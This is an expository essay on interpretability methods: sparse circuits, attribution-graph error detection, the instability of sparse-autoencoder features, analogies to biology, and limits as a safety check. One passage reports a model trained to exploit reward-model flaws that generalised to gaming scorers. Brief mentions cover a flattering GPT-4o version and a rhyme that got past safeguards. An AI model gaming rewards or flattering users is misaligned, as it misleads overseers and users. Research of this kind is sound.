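This case is unusually favourable because the network's design already included taking the smallest value over neighbours, and earlier work had proved that this kind of training would produce the algorithm. The network also takes only two steps, so the test covered only points within two roads of the start.

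### A circuit that fits on a page

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it well, with every other node held at its average activity. Each node was a single neuron or channel, and each edge was a single weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

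In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A reader can state this as a rule (find the opening mark and copy its type) and apply it to an untested string.

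Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head measures how common opening brackets are in the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the result exceeds a threshold, say 0.15.

| Text before the answer | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
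| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the real model. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are strong evidence for the circuit, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes that someone who knew only the task wouldn't expect.

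The researchers studied only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit is also less isolated than it looks in its diagram. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the explanation have another 1,217.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to build leading models this way. Instead, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for whether a quotation mark is single or double and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

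*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models individually, which isn't true of dense models. But one weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways, so an explanation of its role in one task may not hold in another.

### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

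A graph can also help predict a model's mistakes even if no one understands how the model works. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to detect faulty steps in written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They made a graph for each step and reduced it to a list of measurements, such as how many features were active, how strongly they were active and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

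The scores below show how often the classifier ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Best other method | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 55.1% or 69.6% | 90.5% |
| Boolean logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 45.8% or 61.6% | 65.2% |
| School maths problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 44.4% or 57.0% | 70.6% |

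The classifier did best on tasks it had trained on. On a new task, it usually did worse than the best alternative method and sometimes worse than guessing. It had therefore mainly learned what errors look like in particular tasks, not a general sign of bad reasoning.

Even a good ranking can produce many false alarms. To catch 95% of the errors in arithmetic, the classifier would also flag 37% of the correct steps. For Boolean logic, it would flag 79% of them. Only 0.2% of the Boolean logic steps are wrong, so in 1,000 steps the classifier would catch about two errors and flag about 790 correct steps.

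The shape of the graph also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Removing the measurements of how the nodes are connected lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the measurements of the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%. Some of the other measurements, such as the model's confidence in its next token, weren't about the graph's structure.

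Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compared graphs of right and wrong answers to questions about retrieved documents. Graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated in a single node. Guo and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning, but easier questions might produce both different graphs and more right answers. They also interpret one pattern inconsistently, defining it as two nodes that both point to a third but later taking it as a sign that one node passes information to several others.

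Zhao and colleagues came closer to explaining an error by looking at what a feature meant. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the warning to a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

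These interventions show that the two features affected the answers, but they don't show that the graph's shape did. The label "multiplication" suggests a more general explanation, that the model multiplies too early when this feature is too active. Researchers could test this explanation by suppressing the same feature in many new expressions, including some where the model should multiply first.

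## Which of biology's practices transfer to neural networks?

Biologists can see only part of what happens in a cell, and can seldom change it exactly as they want. Interpretability researchers have far better access to a neural network, but are less sure what its parts are. Some of biology's methods therefore transfer better than others.

### What researchers can see and change

| | Cell | Neural network |
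|---|---|---|
| Activity | measurements of some molecules, often averaged over many cells | every activation, on any input |
| Connections | estimates from experiments, with missing and false edges | every weight, exactly |
| Changes | deletions, drugs and added genes, to which the cell may adapt | any value for any weight or activation |
| Repeated runs | differ by chance | give the same numbers |
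| Parts | molecules that chemists can isolate | neurons and attention heads, or features that depend on a trained dictionary |
| Origin | evolution, mostly unrecorded | training, which researchers can record step by step |

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the main obstacle to understanding neural networks is complexity, because nothing about how they learn is hidden.

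This access makes some of biologists' compromises unnecessary. The DREAM5 teams inferred edges from correlations because nobody could look up which genes regulate which. A researcher who can suppress a feature in seconds has little reason to infer its effects from correlations. After a gene deletion, the cell may also compensate before anyone measures the effect, as happened in the mice without *Rpl22*. In a neural network, a researcher can change one activation at one word, choose whether to let later parts of the network respond, and then undo the change.

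Null models, double deletions and predictions of untested cases are as useful for neural networks as they are in biology. Knowing every weight doesn't show whether a pattern is more common than the architecture alone would make it, whether a part has a backup, or whether a diagram holds for new prompts. Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor in the chip they studied, but they still learned little from removing transistors one at a time.

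In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to people who think neural networks are too complex to understand. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability is hopeless. But engineers designed the architecture and the training procedure, not the mechanisms that training produced, so they have no blueprint for those mechanisms.

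Outsiders also have less access than the table suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that several important results come from companies' own reports on models whose weights aren't public, so the results are hard for others to reproduce.

### Are features real parts?

A biochemist can purify a protein, sequence it and check whether another laboratory has the same one. The people who built the five metabolic databases drew the citric acid cycle differently, but they agreed that citrate exists. Researchers have no comparable check for the features of a neural network. They find features by training a second network, and which features they find depends on how they train it.

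Much of the evidence about this comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce its own input rather than an MLP's output. The set of features it learns is called its dictionary.

One problem is feature splitting, where larger dictionaries contain narrower features. This is why the twelve "during" prompts had no "during" feature in common. The narrower features might give a finer view of the model, but splitting can also be an artefact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test on artificial data with only two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the training objective than the best possible dictionary of two. Training a dictionary on such data could therefore produce many features where only two existed.

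In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates in its place. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that activates on 95% of the tokens beginning with S but not on an arbitrary 5%.

An invented example shows why training can produce this. Suppose 10% of all words begin with S, and the word "short" makes up 1% of all words. One feature responds to an initial S and another to "short", each with an activity of 1. Their average total activity is

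0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11.

Now suppose the "short" feature's output vector also encodes that the word begins with S. The general feature can then stay inactive on "short" without worsening the reconstruction, and the average falls to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Training favours this second arrangement because it penalises activity.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found such a case in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. The feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Removing the feature for "short" greatly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. An attribution graph of the model spelling "short" could therefore lack a "starts with S" node, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model uses a special method to spell this word. Across the dictionaries tested, average absorption rates reached about 35%, although this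 figure depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

### Training the dictionary again

One way to check a dictionary is to train a second one, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and counted how many features had a close match in the other dictionary. The share was 42% in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even after nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's features had appeared in no other run. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so being easy to interpret doesn't show that a feature would appear in another run.

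Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because they used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features worsened the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to details such as punctuation and word fragments.

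Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in each run, so they weren't simply noise. Two maps can likewise cover the same ground with grid lines at different angles. A researcher might therefore be right that information lies in that region but wrong to treat one direction within it as a distinct part.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that real features exist. In their theory, a model's activity is built from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

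The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. A feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, and then improved. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised the limit on how many features the smaller dictionaries could use at once, which suggests that some splitting comes from setting that limit too low.

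These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who found less agreement between seeds in larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries may keep the common features and add rare ones that vary from run to run. But Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts, not the transcoder features that appear in attribution graphs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely copy a single neuron of the original model. In late layers of many of the models, these "neuron features" accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They were also much more likely than other features to recur when the seed changed.

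| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match in another seed | Neuron features | Neuron features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of the neuron features in each of these transcoders had a match. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features recur reliably, but their figures support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. In the largest, more than half of the matched features were not neuron features.

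One advantage of neurons is that they exist whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple correction, their replacement model predicted the original's outputs better than transcoders did. Transcoders were better at narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to its phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons may therefore be the more secure parts, but there are too few of them to give every concept its own node.

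Researchers could borrow a remedy from DREAM5, whose organisers combined the networks produced by many teams. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. After some further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the model's activity about as well as an ordinary dictionary. Researchers who publish an attribution graph could report which of its nodes reappear when they rebuild the graph with a second transcoder.

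### Does training give parts a function?

Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. A common justification is that hearts evolved because pumping blood helped animals survive, while the sound is a by-product. Training might justify similar claims about neural networks, since it keeps changes that reduce the model's error.

In some ways training is a better justification than natural selection. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, while training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers can also save copies of a model during training and see what improved when a circuit appeared. Biologists usually have to infer such histories from living species and fossils.

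Training shaped the model's weights, but the features in an attribution graph come from a transcoder trained afterwards. The model's training can therefore give a feature a function only if the feature corresponds to something in the model. Training also produces by-products, as building arches produces spandrels, and interference between features may be one of them.

A complete record of what training rewarded isn't enough to identify the mechanism it produced. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Samuel Marks and others had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model's training data included the claim that reward models give higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Nobody trained it to write such verses, but it wrote them more often as it learned to exploit other flaws. Features related to these flaws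 were active when it began an extra verse, and suppressing them lowered the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%. The model had apparently learned a general strategy for getting high scores from reward models.

The same model *was* trained to recommend chocolate in recipes. When it suggested chocolate as an ingredient for soup, the features for pleasing reward models contributed only weakly, and stronger routes ran from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate". No one could have predicted this difference from the training history alone. As with gene networks, a history of selection suggests what a part might be for, but researchers still have to intervene to find out what it does.

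### A contract for claims about graphs

*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes that interpretability researchers borrow methods from network neuroscience, which has spent two decades analysing graphs of the brain. To make this useful, it asks researchers to accept a "graph contract". While a notation standard such as SBGN fixes what symbols mean, the contract requires researchers to state five things about a claim:

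- which components are the nodes;
- how effects become edges, including what happens to their signs and directions;
- which prompts the graph covers;
- which null model provides the comparison;
- which behaviour the graph should predict.

They should also say what result would refute the claim. According to the paper, statements about a network's overall shape "mainly report preprocessing choices" when these details are missing.

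The paper lists eight claims to test, each with a condition for failure. One is that transformers have a "rich club", meaning that their hubs connect to each other more than one would expect from how many edges they have. The usual measure is

Φ<sub>norm</sub>(*k*) = Φ(*k*) / Φ<sub>rand</sub>(*k*),

where Φ(*k*) is the share of possible edges that exist among nodes with more than *k* edges, and Φ<sub>rand</sub>(*k*) is the average share in the randomised graphs.

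Suppose a researcher uses attention heads as nodes and draws an edge when changing one head has a large enough effect on a later one. The researcher decides how many edges to keep before calculating anything else. The randomised graphs preserve the layer order, the number of edges between each pair of layers, and the number of edges each head has.

In a made-up example, ten of the model's 200 heads have more than 20 edges. They are all in different layers, so 45 edges between them are possible, and 27 exist. The randomised graphs have 18 such edges on average. So Φ(20) = 27/45 = 0.6, Φ<sub>rand</sub>(20) = 18/45 = 0.4, and their ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 or less would have refuted the claim.

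The claim can still fail, because the hubs must also matter to the model's behaviour. To test this, the researcher finds the 20 heads whose removal does the most damage on a new set of prompts. Ten heads chosen at random would include one of these 20 on average. The claim passes if the ten hubs include six of them, but fails if they include only one, despite the ratio of 1.5.

This second condition may be too easy to meet. A head becomes a hub by having large effects on other heads, so removing it will probably do more damage than removing a random head, whether or not the hubs form a club. A fairer test would compare the hubs with heads that have equally large effects but few connections to one another. Another example in the paper comes closer to this, because a graph statistic fails in that example if it predicts no better than a simple count of components.

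"A Path Already Walked" reports no experiments on transformers, so it doesn't show whether any of the eight claims is true. It also warns that researchers have many choices to make. Three reasonable options for each of five choices give 3⁵ = 243 versions of an analysis, and some will probably look interesting by chance. A contract helps most if researchers write it before they see the results. It requires them to state where their nodes came from, but it can't establish whether those nodes are real parts.

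### The case for describing first

A researcher required to name a null model and a predicted behaviour before looking at anything might never find what nobody expected. Lindsey and colleagues want to examine a model with as few assumptions as possible. They expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable. They compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and note that descriptive work preceded many conceptual advances in biology.

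"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, though this rate is hard to measure precisely. It adds that the published cases are the successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The rate is based on judgements about explanations, so it isn't comparable with a graph's replacement score or with the share of activity that a transcoder reproduces.

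One success in four is a good rate for exploration. The researchers say that when the method works, someone experienced can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes, although the overall picture takes longer. They also believe they found mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, although they didn't write down their guesses beforehand.

The same rate would be poor for a safety check. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and a method would detect it one time in four and never raise a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to

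(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

Lindsey and colleagues agree that finding no problem would be only weak evidence of safety. They call their method a stepping stone and expect to replace it.

The microscope comparison is persuasive for discoveries that hold up in the original model, such as the effect of the reward-model features on the extra verse. It is weaker for the features themselves, because two dictionaries trained from different seeds can divide the same activity differently, while two good microscopes show the same cell. Exploration doesn't need an agreed standard, but a claim that a particular feature is part of the model should still hold when a different dictionary is used.

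Potts conceded in 2025 that he could point to no case where interpretability had made AI safer. He gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed a circuit to find its causes or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term, while investing seriously in interpretability for the long term.

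### Looking for general laws instead

Some researchers think biology is the wrong science to imitate, or at least not the only one. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, argues that the search for features and circuits makes an already complicated model more complicated by adding extra networks and millions of features to label. It recommends the approach of thermodynamics, which describes a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule.

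Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics" along these lines. It would predict broad statistics of how networks learn, and they hope it will become a physics of deep learning to complement interpretability's biology. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are an early example, and researchers can test them without labelling any features. If a model's error falls by 7% every time its size doubles, three doublings reduce the error to 0.93³ ≈ 80% of its original value.

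Biologists have benefited from results of this kind, such as the theorem about integral feedback. But just as that theorem doesn't identify the proteins in a bacterium, a scaling law can't show why a model answered "Austin".

A commenter on the essay objects that a broad average would also miss the failures that matter most for safety. A single number that summarises millions of parameters won't show that someone can get past a model's safeguards with a one-sentence rhyme. The commenter adds that a variable is valuable only if researchers can use it to steer the model easily and predictably. By that standard, a general law could be very useful for deciding how to train the next model, but to learn why the rhyme worked, a company would still have to look at what happened inside the model on that prompt.
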